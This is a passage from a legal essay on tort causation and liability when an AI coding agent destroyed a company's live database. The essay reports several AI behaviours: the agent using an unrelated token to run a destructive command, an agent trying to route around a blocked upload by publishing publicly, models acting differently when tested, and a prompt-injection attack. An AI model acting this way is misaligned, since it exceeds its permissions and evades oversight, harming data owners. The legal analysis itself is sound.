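The exception solves the alert case if it is extended to omissions. The missing alert would have been a but-for cause if someone had been on duty, and the empty rota would have been one if the alert had worked. Each omission therefore counts as a cause, and the rental firm can sue both companies. Courts have not reliably reasoned this way. David Fischer cites a New Hampshire case in which one driver turned in front of an oncoming car without signalling and another driver was not looking. The court held that the missing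 signal was not a cause. In a 1990 Montana case, however, a bank had not disclosed information to a business that might have failed anyway in a poor economy. The court saw the resemblance to the merging fires and let the jury decide.

Applying *Anderson* to every omission would go too far, though. David Fischer discusses 1920s New York litigation over a missing life buoy, in which a barge captain who could not swim fell overboard and sank before anyone could have thrown him one. If he had stayed afloat, the missing buoy would have been a but-for cause, so the exception would treat it as a cause of his death even though a buoy could not have saved him. It would also treat a missing alert as a cause of data loss when the data was beyond recovery after nine seconds and no one could have responded in time. The sensible limit is to relax the but-for test only when the other omission was also wrongful,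 because then wrongdoing has left the claimant worse off and the only remaining question is who is responsible for it.

English law has a doctrine that comes close to this, called material contribution to damage. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce added it to the final version of its statement on AI harms, which Lavy, Munden and colleagues, a team of six lawyers, drafted and the Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. The Taskforce is a LawTech UK initiative supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind any court, but English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider.

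According to the statement, there is "no reason in principle" why courts could not apply material contribution to AI harms (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, 2026). Lawyers who have summarised the statement disagree about when the doctrine applies, and the outcome of the alert case would depend on which reading is right.

*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives two conditions, that there are several wrongdoers and that the damage would not have occurred without their collective conduct. The host and its customer meet both. Mishcon de Reya describes contributions that were individually neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. That would exclude the alert case, because either omission was enough to prevent a rescue. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes a harm that "would have occurred in any event". Taken literally, that would cover losses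 that no amount of care could have prevented.

The statement's example does not settle the matter, at least as *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) retells it. Two waste plants, one of them run by an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. If the threshold is 10 units and each plant discharges 6, removing either plant's waste leaves the river below the threshold, so each is a but-for cause and the doctrine is unnecessary. If each discharges 12, neither is a but-for cause, but each is sufficient. Contributions can be neither necessary nor sufficient only if there are at least three plants. If three plants discharge 6 units each, any two together cross the threshold, but no single plant does.

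Mandagere's version explains the doctrine best. It covers both the plants that discharge 12 units each and the three that discharge 6, and it excludes losses that would have happened without any wrongdoing. It also fits better with a 2023 judgment reported by ICLR. A trial judge had held a company liable for a worker's Parkinson's disease because its breach had materially contributed to the disease, whether or not the worker would have developed it anyway. The Court of Appeal allowed the company's appeal.

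However, the Taskforce may be too confident. Mishcon de Reya reports that the UK Supreme Court recently endorsed material contribution as a general principle, but the Court of Appeal has been restricting its use. In 2025 the Court of Appeal again confined it to narrow limits and refused to let it replace the but-for test, according to LexisNexis' *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025). In England, a rental firm's claim over the alert would be arguable but not certain to succeed. Its claim over the missing delay or the missing backup would not depend on material contribution.

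### Whether anyone would have read the prompt

Even an ordinary but-for claim requires proof of what would have happened without the alleged fault. In *Hattiesburg Chero-Cola Bottling Co. v. Price*, a 1926 Mississippi case, the claimant blamed a truck's defective brake but had no evidence connecting the defect to the injury. The state's Supreme Court overturned the judgment in the claimant's favour and saw no need for a new trial.

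David Fischer uses the example of a steam locomotive without a spark arrester to explain why it is especially hard to prove that an omission caused harm. The claimant must show that a spark from the engine landed on the plant that caught fire, that it started the fire, and that an arrester would have stopped it. The last point is easy to prove if the arrester would catch 99.9 percent of sparks, and harder if it would catch 70 percent. If the claim is that the manufacturer should have warned the railway to fit an arrester, the claimant must also show that the railway would have read and followed the warning.

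A separate backup is like the better arrester because restoring a sound copy is routine and, unlike a permission prompt, does not depend on anyone's vigilance at the moment of the deletion. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users of its coding agent stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts.

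That figure doesn't show how often people reject dangerous commands, which is what matters here. Most prompts concern harmless commands, and a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replace an ordinary prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

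Civil courts ask whether the safeguard would probably have prevented the harm, meaning a chance of more than half. A reviewer shown a prompt would have had a 13.6 percent chance of catching the dangerous command, which is far below that threshold. Even five such reviewers, making mistakes independently, would have had only about a 52 percent chance of catching it.

A claimant could point to several limits in the study. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at risk, and they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic was also promoting the automated alternative to prompts, and as a possible defendant it would benefit from showing that prompts would not have helped. The prompts came from Claude Code, whereas PocketOS used Cursor. A host's warning that names a production database and makes the user type that name might also work much better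 than another request to run a command. When Anthropic's users see whole plans, they reject 39 percent of them, which suggests that people do read some requests, although many of the rejected plans were presumably unwanted rather than dangerous.

Evidence about the particular person matters too. Crane had written project rules forbidding destructive commands he had not requested, so he would surely have refused this one if he had read it. Whether he would have read it depends on how many prompts he had already approved that day and whether he usually read them, which the session log might show. If he had switched prompts off, a better prompt inside the agent would have made no difference. This is common, as 62 percent of Claude Code users have either bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

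A claimant might do better to argue that the agent provider should have blocked dangerous commands automatically. Anthropic's automated check stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, which is easily enough to make prevention probable. But Anthropic had spent months strengthening that check before it published the figure in August 2026, so the claimant would need to show what a reasonable provider could have offered in April and how well it would have worked then.

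Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. David Fischer notes that people who say they would have followed a warning are often unreliable witnesses, because they have an interest in the answer and are speculating after the event. Some US courts exclude such testimony. Others help claimants by accepting weak evidence when the missing precaution was meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened, or by presuming that the precaution would have worked unless the defendant shows otherwise. That presumption suits a missing warning about what a token can do better than it suits a missing prompt, because defendants can now produce figures on how seldom people stop a dangerous command.

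English courts are more cautious about using probabilities to make up for missing proof of causation. In *Fairchild*, a case about a cancer caused by asbestos, the House of Lords allowed claimants to succeed by showing that a breach had materially increased the risk, because science could not identify which exposure was responsible. The Taskforce's statement raises the possibility of a similar approach to opaque AI systems. But A&O Shearman's *AI liability* points out that courts have not used the *Fairchild* rule outside personal injury. The High Court also refused to accept a contribution to risk in place of a contribution to harm in claims over Covid deaths in care homes, according to CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*. A rental firm could not expect to win merely by showing that a prompt would have improved its chances by 13.6 percent.

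### Rerunning the agent

With software, unlike in the barge captain's case, an expert can rebuild the situation, add the missing safeguard and run the agent again. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce expects courts to accept such experiments as evidence, including simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails.

Testing some safeguards hardly requires an AI model. To find out whether a 48-hour delay would have saved the volume, an expert can send the same command to a copy of Railway's system with the delay in place. A model has to run when the safeguard works by changing the agent's behaviour, as a clearer instruction or better training would, or when the agent could have reacted to being blocked. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. If Railway had rejected the token, PocketOS's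 agent might have stopped, or it might have searched for another token. The expert should therefore let the simulation continue after the first refusal.

Models do not give the same output every time, so one rerun proves little. Suppose an expert runs the original situation 1,000 times and the agent deletes the database in 40 of them. With a clearer instruction, it does so in 10 of 1,000 runs. The court already knows that the deletion happened, so it needs to know how many of the 40 deletions the clearer instruction would have prevented. At most 10 would still have happened, so the instruction would have prevented at least 30, or 75 percent. The defendant could not show that the instruction hardly mattered by pointing out that the agent behaved well 96 percent of the time without it. In general, if the deletion rate is *p* without the safeguard and *q* with it, the chance that the safeguard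 would have prevented the actual deletion is at least (*p* − *q*) / *p*. That chance exceeds one half whenever the safeguard cuts the rate by more than half.

This calculation depends on how accurately the incident can be reconstructed. The developer may have withdrawn the model, the agent provider may have changed its hidden instructions, and Railway has since altered the deletion route. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test, a problem that arises in the UK AI Security Institute's replays of one of its own incidents. An expert who can choose among many settings can keep trying them until one produces the client's preferred answer, so the parties should agree on the setup before anyone sees the results.

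Records matter more than computing power here, because without the session log nobody knows what to rerun. If the log is missing because a defendant carelessly failed to keep it, English courts can judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere traces this approach to *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), and the Taskforce suggests applying it to application developers who should have recorded a system's inputs. The approach would help a rental firm against an agent provider that kept no logs, but not against Railway, which had no control over the logs.

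An expert can rerun the events to show that a prompt would have appeared on Crane's screen, and can even show the prompt to a thousand other people. But these tests cannot establish whether Crane himself would have read it that Friday afternoon.

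## When a later act or omission ends an earlier party's liability

A defendant may accept that its carelessness was a but-for cause of the loss and still argue that a later event made the loss somebody else's responsibility. A later act or event that contributes to the harm is called an intervening cause. If it ends the earlier wrongdoer's liability, it is called a superseding cause, or in English law it is said to break the chain of causation. If Railway won this argument against a rental firm, the firm would recover nothing from Railway, however careless Railway had been, and would have to pursue other companies that might be less able to pay.

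Whether a cause is intervening depends on whose conduct the court is judging. In a claim against PocketOS, the agent's command is an intervening cause because it came after Crane had stored the token. In a claim against Railway, both the command and Crane's storage of the token are intervening causes, because Railway had designed its tokens before either happened.

| Defendant | Alleged fault | Later events it could blame |
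|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Training a model that guessed when it should have asked | Cursor's product design, PocketOS's token, Railway's instant deletion |
| Cursor | Selling an agent that could run a destructive command without approval | PocketOS's settings and token, the agent's command, Railway's instant deletion |
| Railway | Giving tokens too much power and deletions no delay | PocketOS's storage of the token, the agent's command |
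| PocketOS | Leaving a powerful token within reach and keeping no recent separate backup | The agent's command, Railway's instant deletion |

Some of these faults continued until the moment of the deletion. On any day before 24 April, Railway could have added a delay and PocketOS could have made a backup, so neither omission clearly came after the other. They are concurrent causes, meaning wrongs that contribute to the same harm, and neither company can easily argue that the other's later omission ended its own liability. That argument suits a party that had finished its work and lost control of it, such as a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can still change it.

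### When an agent acts on a gap somebody left

PocketOS and Railway each left a gap that let the agent's command cause the damage. Under section 449 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), a later act, whether innocent, careless or criminal, does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that act was part of what made the defendant negligent.

The Restatement (Third) states a broader principle in section 29, which limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. Section 34 applies the same limit when an independent act or a force of nature also contributed to the harm. In *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, Kowert (2017) quotes Judge Posner's illustration of why a later act often does not end the earlier party's liability: a zoo that lets a tiger escape is still liable when the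 tiger mauls someone.

The principle can also help a defendant. In one of the Restatement's examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing her the gun was careless because it might go off. The broken toe did not result from that risk, so the hunter is not liable for it.

In the PocketOS case, leaving the token where the agent could read it was careless because someone or something, such as a thief, a hurried employee, a faulty script or an agent, might use it to damage live systems. The deletion was that kind of damage, so the agent's command does not excuse PocketOS. But suppose the outage closed a rental office, and a passing car hit a driver who was waiting on the pavement outside. PocketOS's carelessness would be a but-for cause of that injury too, but road accidents are not among the risks that make it careless to leave a token exposed.

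*Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.*, a 1980 decision of New York's highest court, is the standard case on whether a later act ends an earlier party's liability. Harold Derdiarian was sealing a gas main in a street excavation, which Felix had protected with a single wooden barricade. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure, drove through the barricade and hit Derdiarian, who was splashed with boiling enamel and set alight. Felix blamed the driver, but the court upheld the verdict against Felix because a car entering the site was "the very same risk which renders the actor negligent", whatever caused it to enter.

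Railway's complaint about a "rogue customer AI" resembles Felix's complaint about the driver. Railway had introduced its 48-hour delay for people who might select the wrong environment, and the agent did just that. A person had made a similar mistake on 13 April. The danger was that the wrong volume would be deleted, and it hardly matters whether an engineer or a language model deleted it.

English courts reach similar results but hesitate more when the later act is a person's deliberate choice. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out and left the front door unlocked, and a thief came in and stole jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable, even though the thief had acted freely and criminally, because the decorator should have guarded against theft.

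*Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) extended this reasoning to people in the defendant's charge. Seven young offenders on an island in Poole Harbour took one yacht and damaged another after the officers responsible for them had allegedly gone to bed. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable to the damaged yacht's owner, but Lord Reid added that a human act breaks the chain of causation unless it was "very likely".

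That test could help a company whose agent seldom makes destructive mistakes. If an agent would delete the database in 4 percent of attempts at a task, a deletion in any one attempt is unlikely. But over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one deletion is about 87 percent. A court would have to decide whether to consider one attempt or the whole period in which the company left the gap open. The whole period makes more sense, because PocketOS's carelessness lasted as long as the token stayed in the file.

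English judges have also disagreed about Lord Reid's test. In *Lamb v Camden* (1981), a council's contractors broke a water main and made a house uninhabitable, and squatters later damaged the empty house. The Court of Appeal held that the council was not liable for the squatters' damage, but the judges gave different reasons. The result is easier to explain under Section 29, because the risk created by breaking a water main is water damage rather than damage by squatters.

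The question is harder when the later act is a deliberate attack. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, and the agent reads the page and deletes the database. Older US courts would probably have held that the attacker's crime ended everyone else's liability. Kowert describes a case in which a railway spilled gasoline into a street and a man's match ignited it. The railway would remain liable if the man had been lighting a cigar, but not if he had started the fire on purpose. According to Kowert, most modern courts ask only whether the later act was foreseeable, however blameworthy it was. Under that approach, the attacker's crime does not excuse a deployer who was at fault for letting an agent with a powerful token read untrusted pages.

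The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is more protective of developers. Freshfields explain that it compares them with a knife manufacturer, which is not generally liable for a stabbing because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. The Taskforce makes exceptions for AI that is obviously dangerous and for defendants who had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. A&O Shearman doubt the comparison because misusing an AI model can have far more serious and widespread consequences than misusing a knife. Unlike a knife manufacturer, which has no particular responsibility for the person who gets stabbed, PocketOS was also looking after its customers' bookings, much as the decorator was looking after the house.

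### Whether an agent's choice can break the chain

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed human act normally prevents an earlier wrong from counting as the cause of what follows. The House of Lords used this idea in a 2007 criminal case, holding that a drug dealer had not caused a man's death by supplying heroin that the man chose to inject. A company might argue by analogy that an autonomous agent made its own choice.

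For most accidents, a court can reject this argument without deciding whether software can act freely. If the PocketOS agent believed, insofar as it had beliefs, that the deletion would affect only staging, its act was not informed. A human contractor who made the same mistake would not have broken the chain of causation either. The question of freedom becomes important only if an agent recognises live data and destroys it anyway.

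For those cases, the Taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child. Mandagere explains that courts usually do not treat a child's act as breaking the chain of causation, even if the child acted deliberately and voluntarily. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), for example, a man left two horses unattended in a busy street, and they bolted when a boy threw a stone at them. A police officer was hurt stopping them, and the court held the horses' owners liable. The boy meant to throw the stone, but the risk of such mischief was one of the reasons not to leave the horses there.

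Comparing an agent to a child is useful because it separates the ability to choose from legal responsibility for the choice. The comparison is limited because adults know from long experience what children tend to do and usually understand a task better than the child does, whereas an agent may know far more about databases than the person supervising it. It also doesn't identify the adult in charge. Anthropic shaped the agent's general behaviour, Cursor gave it tools and PocketOS gave it the task, so each could arguably be the parent.

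The Taskforce recognised in its draft that an AI's output is neither a natural event nor another person's act, the two usual categories of intervening cause. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), a UK group that speaks for injured claimants, agreed. In its response, *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), APIL warned against treating an AI system's learned behaviour as a new intervening act, because injured people might then have nobody to sue. In the United States, the classification would matter little under section 34, which applies the same test to human acts and forces of nature.

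The argument from learning also fits current agents poorly. In 2017, Kowert imagined a robot butler that becomes racist after living with a racist owner. There, the owner's influence is a real later event. But most coding agents run on a model that does not retrain itself as customers use it. Only the task, the instructions and the files within reach changed between the model's release and the deletion. The tendency to guess was probably already there when Anthropic released the model.

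A more practical reason to reject the defence is that companies could avoid liability by using an AI if it could count as an intervening agent, as *Legal Causation and AI* (2024), a chapter on private law, points out. An employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work, but that does not cover AI because the rule requires a person to have committed a wrong. If the agent's choice also broke the chain of causation, PocketOS could escape liability for a deletion by giving an engineer's job to software. A California statute, AB 316, rules out one version of the defence.

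The Taskforce reached much the same conclusion for England. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's view that a developer, a deployer or both are "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". More autonomy weakens the excuse that a user was in control, but it can also make it harder to find a particular careless act by the developer. Pinsent Masons' inference that more autonomy makes a developer's liability more likely is therefore too simple. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce also accepted that courts may struggle to hold providers of highly autonomous agents liable unless tort law develops further.

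### When the deployer does not catch a supplier's mistake

Suppose Anthropic or Cursor was careless, and PocketOS then failed to guard against the result. Under section 452 of the Restatement (Second), a third person's failure to prevent the harm is not a superseding cause. Without this rule, Anthropic could blame Cursor for not adding an approval step, Cursor could blame PocketOS for not limiting the token, and only the last careless company would have to pay claimants.

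Under the one exception in Section 452, a third person's failure to prevent the harm ends the earlier party's liability if the duty to prevent it has shifted entirely to that third person. The Restatement's commentary lists considerations, rather than a formula, for deciding when the duty has shifted. They include how serious the danger is, what the third person knows, how likely that person is to take care, and how much time has passed.

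PocketOS's suppliers could first point to their warnings. Railway's documentation included the line about wiping a volume and losing its backups, and a supplier of agents may tell users to review every command. But a warning does not necessarily transfer the duty. In *Balido v. Improved Machinery*, a 1972 California case, a manufacturer had told the owner of an old moulding press that it was unsafe and had offered to sell the missing safety equipment. The owner did nothing, and the press injured a worker. The appeals court would not excuse the manufacturer as a matter of law and left the question to a jury. The rental firms were in the worker's position, because a warning to PocketOS gave them no way to protect themselves.

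A supplier can rely on the user's review only if that review works. The Taskforce's example is a tool that reads medical scans. According to A&O Shearman, the developer may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool made harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. Anthropic's own experiment, in which only 13.6 percent of testers rejected a dangerous command, suggests the same may be true of coding agents. The result helps Anthropic argue that a prompt would not have prevented the loss, but makes it much harder to argue that responsibility passed to whoever was reading the prompts.

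The buyer's expertise is a better argument, but it applies only to dangers an expert would know about. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer need not warn a trained air-conditioning technician of a danger that people in his trade should already understand. PocketOS, a software company, did not need a warning that deleting a volume destroys data. But it was much less obvious that a token made for managing domains could delete one.

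*Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), a Canadian case that the Taskforce cites, similarly limits reliance on experts. A breast implant had ruptured, and its manufacturer had not adequately warned surgeons of that risk. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a manufacturer can leave it to a doctor to warn the patient only if the doctor knows about as much as the manufacturer does. Even an expert customer is an outsider to the supplier's system. Railway knew exactly what its tokens could do, and Crane says he did not.

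Anthropic and Cursor can also argue that PocketOS controlled what the agent could reach. Anthropic could not see the token before the agent found it and could not limit what the token could do. But PocketOS's control proves only that PocketOS had a duty of its own. To prove that Anthropic's duty shifted to PocketOS, Anthropic would have to show that it could reasonably leave the whole problem to deployers.

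Railway has a weaker claim on this point because it controlled the deletion route throughout and could have added the delay at any time without PocketOS's help. The Taskforce thinks a company that issues updates to address safety risks may be more likely to have accepted a duty. A&O Shearman note that this could discourage updates, but they expect companies to worry more about liability for leaving a known fault unfixed. Railway had already fixed the dashboard, which makes it hard to argue that safe deletion had become the customer's job.

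A supplier might instead argue that it expected the deployer to test the agent. English law has long treated such inspections as relevant. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the case of the snail in the ginger beer, the manufacturer sold the drink in a sealed opaque bottle that nobody would inspect before someone drank from it. A later party's chance to inspect a product is not enough to excuse the manufacturer, but that party's actual knowledge of the danger may be. In *Taylor v Rover* (1966), an employer kept a badly hardened chisel in use after it had injured one employee, and a splinter from it then injured another man's eye. The court held that the employer's decision to keep using a chisel it knew was dangerous relieved the manufacturer of liability.

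Summaries of the Taskforce's work differ on whether insufficient testing is enough by itself to protect a model developer. Bristows' *Can AI be sued* reports that the draft protects developers where the use was unforeseeable and someone further down the chain had not tested it enough. Freshfields and A&O Shearman describe the final statement as covering uses that were either unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. The difference could decide a claim against Anthropic. The company plainly foresaw that people would use its model to write code, so PocketOS's failure to test would not protect it under the first version but might under the second.

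The first version is fairer, because testing by a deployer may not reveal the fault. If an agent makes a destructive mistake once in 1,000 tasks, a deployer that tries it on 100 tasks has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing the mistake. A developer can run far more tests. An inspection should relieve the developer of liability only if the deployer could realistically have found the danger.

A later party takes on more responsibility when it knows about a hazard and tries to deal with it. Kowert describes *Braun v. New Hope Township*, in which a farmer's tractor broke a "road closed" sign in the middle of a road. The township learned of this and put the sign back up, but shorter and at the side of the road. After an accident a month later, the court held that the township's negligent repair ended the farmer's liability. Cursor would have a similar argument if PocketOS had known about the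 bug in Plan Mode and had replaced that protection with a faulty control of its own.

Grigorev's case shows how liability might shift from an agent's developer to its user, because he overruled the agent's advice to keep his two projects separate. If one of his students sued Anthropic over the lost work, Anthropic could argue that he understood the danger, had an easy way to avoid it and chose not to. But the agent's advice did not include a warning that it would later run a command to destroy everything.

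Courts now have less need to find that a duty has shifted. Kowert argues that they increasingly let a jury reduce an earlier party's share of the fault instead of ending its liability. English law has a similar alternative when the claimant was careless. Contributory negligence "can reduce but not extinguish liability", according to the Taskforce's statement, quoted by Pinsent Masons. The Taskforce's examples include ignoring a supplier's warnings and failing to step in when errors first appear. PocketOS had little opportunity to step in because the deletion took nine seconds.

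### What a company should have foreseen

The answers so far depend on whether a company should have foreseen the harm, which depends on how the court describes that harm. Two British cases show how much this can matter. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were foreseeable, even if the explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), an asbestos cover fell into a vat of molten liquid, and a chemical reaction that nobody knew about made the liquid erupt. The Court of Appeal rejected the injured worker's claim, although a splash from the falling cover would have been foreseeable.

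In judging whether a harm was foreseeable, it is better to describe the harm in terms of what the missing safeguard was for. A backup protects against the loss of stored data, whatever causes it, and a rental firm would describe its harm as that loss. Railway might prefer to call it a loss caused by an agent that met a credential mismatch in a test environment, searched an unrelated file for a token and guessed wrongly what a command would do, but almost any accident is unforeseeable if it is described in enough detail.

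Courts have found injuries foreseeable even after some very odd sequences of events. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) lists an unexpected chain of events among the reasons that a US negligence claim may fail. But in the case it cites for this, *Bunting v. Hogsett*, the court held that a passenger's injury was foreseeable. A locomotive had collided with the passenger's train, run round a circular track and hit the train again, causing the injury.

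The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, applies the distinction to the example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The robot had passed an enormous number of safety tests, and nobody knows whether it mistook the child for rubbish or decided that the house would stay cleaner without the child's interference. The manufacturer could say that it had no reason to expect either. The Law Commission answers that harm to an infant from a robot moving around the same rooms is foreseeable, however unlikely and whatever the mechanism. The manufacturer may still win, because it did not breach its duty if it took every reasonable precaution.

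This reasoning could make every harm from AI foreseeable, since, as the Law Commission puts it, "unexpected outcomes are expected". A claimant should therefore have to describe the risk at least as specifically as "an agent that can delete volumes may delete the wrong one", using only what people knew before the accident. A company can identify the danger and several cheap precautions from that description, but it couldn't tell from "the agent may behave strangely" what to protect or how.

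A risk can meet that standard and still be too small on its own to justify a precaution. Kowert describes a stricter approach, under which the risk of the harm that occurred must have been enough by itself to make the defendant careless, and a more modern one, under which that harm need only be among those whose combined risk made the defendant careless. A company might not pay for a separate backup solely because of its AI agent, but the combined risk from agents, bugs, attackers and tired employees clearly justifies one. The second approach is more sensible here because companies buy a backup to protect against all these risks together.

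Published incidents change what a company should have foreseen. US juries consider what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, as Abungu explains, and courts warn them against hindsight. By 24 April 2026, an agent made by the software company Replit had deleted a live database (in July 2025, and widely reported), the Financial Times had reported on Amazon's Kiro (in February 2026), and Grigorev had described his own loss (in March). None of the four companies in the PocketOS case could credibly say that losing a live database to a coding agent was unimaginable. The loss of the Swedish television season cannot count against them, because it happened later, in October 2026.

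Publicity affects companies differently. The earlier incidents showed what agents might do, but not what a Railway domain token could do. Railway's own records and its customers' complaints are much better evidence of that. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals started a fire in an empty cinema and it spread to neighbouring buildings. The owner was not liable, in part because nobody had told it about earlier attempts to start fires there. Railway, by contrast, had the customer's report of 13 April.

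Each new incident also makes deployers look more careless. If a supplier should know that agents delete databases, so should a software company that gives an agent access to its files. Publicity about these incidents strengthens a rental firm's case against both PocketOS and its suppliers, but its effect on PocketOS's own claim against those suppliers is less certain.

Some scholars, several of whom Abungu surveys, think that unpredictable behaviour should protect developers more than these rules do. Yavar Bathaee asks how a reasonable person could foresee what an AI system will do if its own builders cannot. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland argue that a system's unforeseeable actions often break the causal link between a human error and the harm. Their best argument is that negligence law requires reasonable steps to avoid harm, but a developer cannot choose the right training or tests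 for a failure it has no means of anticipating.

That point carries weight in a claim that Anthropic should have trained its model differently, but very little in a claim about missing limits on access, deletion delays or backups, because these work without anyone predicting what the agent will do. The less predictable an agent is, the stronger the case for such safeguards, so it would be perverse to let a company use unpredictability as an excuse for omitting them.

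Abungu goes further and argues that unpredictability comes partly from developers' choices. Developers could build more transparent systems, such as simple decision trees, but they choose large neural networks because these perform better. They also choose to give a system a goal and let it work out how to reach it. Abungu argues that developers who make these choices should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability. Abungu is not persuaded by the reply that the whole industry builds AI this way, because courts have often held that a common practice was still careless.

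The argument shows why developers should be responsible for some unexpected behavior, but it doesn't show that they were careless. No decision tree can do the work of a modern coding agent, so Abungu's safer design would be a different and much less useful product. The argument also applies to deployers. PocketOS used an agent because the agent could work out the steps by itself, so PocketOS also chose to accept some unpredictability.

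Abungu proposes a modest change to how judges decide whether a developer owed a duty. In many US states, a judge can dismiss a case at the duty stage because the particular injury was not foreseeable. Abungu would have judges ask instead whether a personal injury resulted from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the developer's agent. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. Juries would still decide whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote. Abungu deliberately excludes purely financial loss, so the change would help a patient whose operation an agent had wrongly postponed, but not a rental firm that had lost its bookings.

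*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes that developers should owe a duty to avoid economic and emotional injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. It also proposes letting a claimant reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model did something like an intentional wrong or crime, or clearly fell short of the safety that people could legitimately expect.

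The PocketOS deletion fits the second proposal better than the first. People can legitimately expect a coding agent not to destroy live data while fixing a problem in staging, so a rental firm could probably offer enough evidence of carelessness for a jury. It is harder to say whether Anthropic owed the firm a duty at all. The agent used a token from an unrelated file to delete a volume, which looks like serious wrongdoing if one emphasises the lack of permission, but like an ordinary blunder if one emphasises the wrong guess. The firm might therefore still lose because the model had not behaved badly enough to create a duty.

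Ramakrishnan also worries that liability will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. The foreseeability test adds to that problem, because a developer that records a dangerous tendency in its model creates evidence for a future claimant. The law counters this by also holding companies liable for what they should have known. That works for database deletion, which was already in the news, but much less well for a danger that only the developer could discover, because a claimant would have to prove that a careful developer would have found it.

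## Separating the loss a safeguard would have prevented

A liable company may still owe only part of the loss, because its omission may have made the damage worse without causing all of it. Narrower access rights or an approval step would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. A separate backup would only have limited the damage, because the rental firms would still have been without their booking data until someone restored it. A delay before deletion can prevent the loss if the database keeps running while the deletion is pending, but otherwise it can only limit the loss.

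### A hypothetical loss of 200,000 dollars

A hypothetical company sells booking software, and its AI agent deletes the live database. With a good backup, the company would restore its data within hours and lose $20,000 to downtime, but without one it would lose $200,000. The missing backup therefore accounts for $180,000 of the loss. The agent's error is a cause of the whole $200,000, because the company would not have needed a backup if the agent hadn't deleted the database.

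| Part of the loss | With a good backup | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 dollars of downtime | Would have happened anyway | The agent's error and the missing safeguards that would have stopped it |
| 180,000 dollars from losing the records | Would not have happened | All of those, and the missing backup |

US lawyers call a loss divisible when they can trace its parts to different causes. Under section 26 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability, a court or jury first splits a divisible loss into parts that it cannot split further, then allocates responsibility for each part separately. The evidence must provide a reasonable basis for finding that someone's fault caused only part of the loss, and for deciding how large that part is. A 2009 decision on a petrol additive, *In Re Methyl Tertiary Butyl Ether Litigation*, quotes the Restatement as placing the burden of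 proof on whoever alleges that the damages are divisible.

Schachtman Law's *Avoiding Apportionment in Favor of Joint & Several Liabilities* (2021) reproduces simpler examples from the older rule, section 433A of the Restatement (Second). In one, five similar dogs kill ten sheep. A owns three of the dogs and B owns two. Each owner pays for the share of the killing done by their own dogs, so A pays for six sheep and B for four.

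The database loss doesn't divide like that, because the agent's error and the missing backup were both necessary for 180,000 of the 200,000 dollars lost. Avoiding the error would have saved the company 200,000 dollars, and keeping a backup would have saved 180,000. Those savings add up to 380,000 dollars, nearly twice the loss, because the 180,000 is counted twice. Charging 180,000 dollars to whoever should have kept the backup and 20,000 to whoever was at fault for the error would treat the error as if it had caused only the downtime. Subtraction therefore gives the most that a party responsible only for the backup should pay, but it doesn't determine who should pay the 180,000.

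The 180,000 figure also depends on how recent the backup would have been. If a careful company would have backed up its data every night, it would still have lost the day's bookings in an afternoon deletion, so the missing backup would account for slightly less than 180,000. PocketOS's real loss would be harder to divide, since it had a three-month-old copy and Railway recovered the rest within days. A better backup would mostly have saved PocketOS the cost of working without recent records during those days.

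### Cars that make crashes worse

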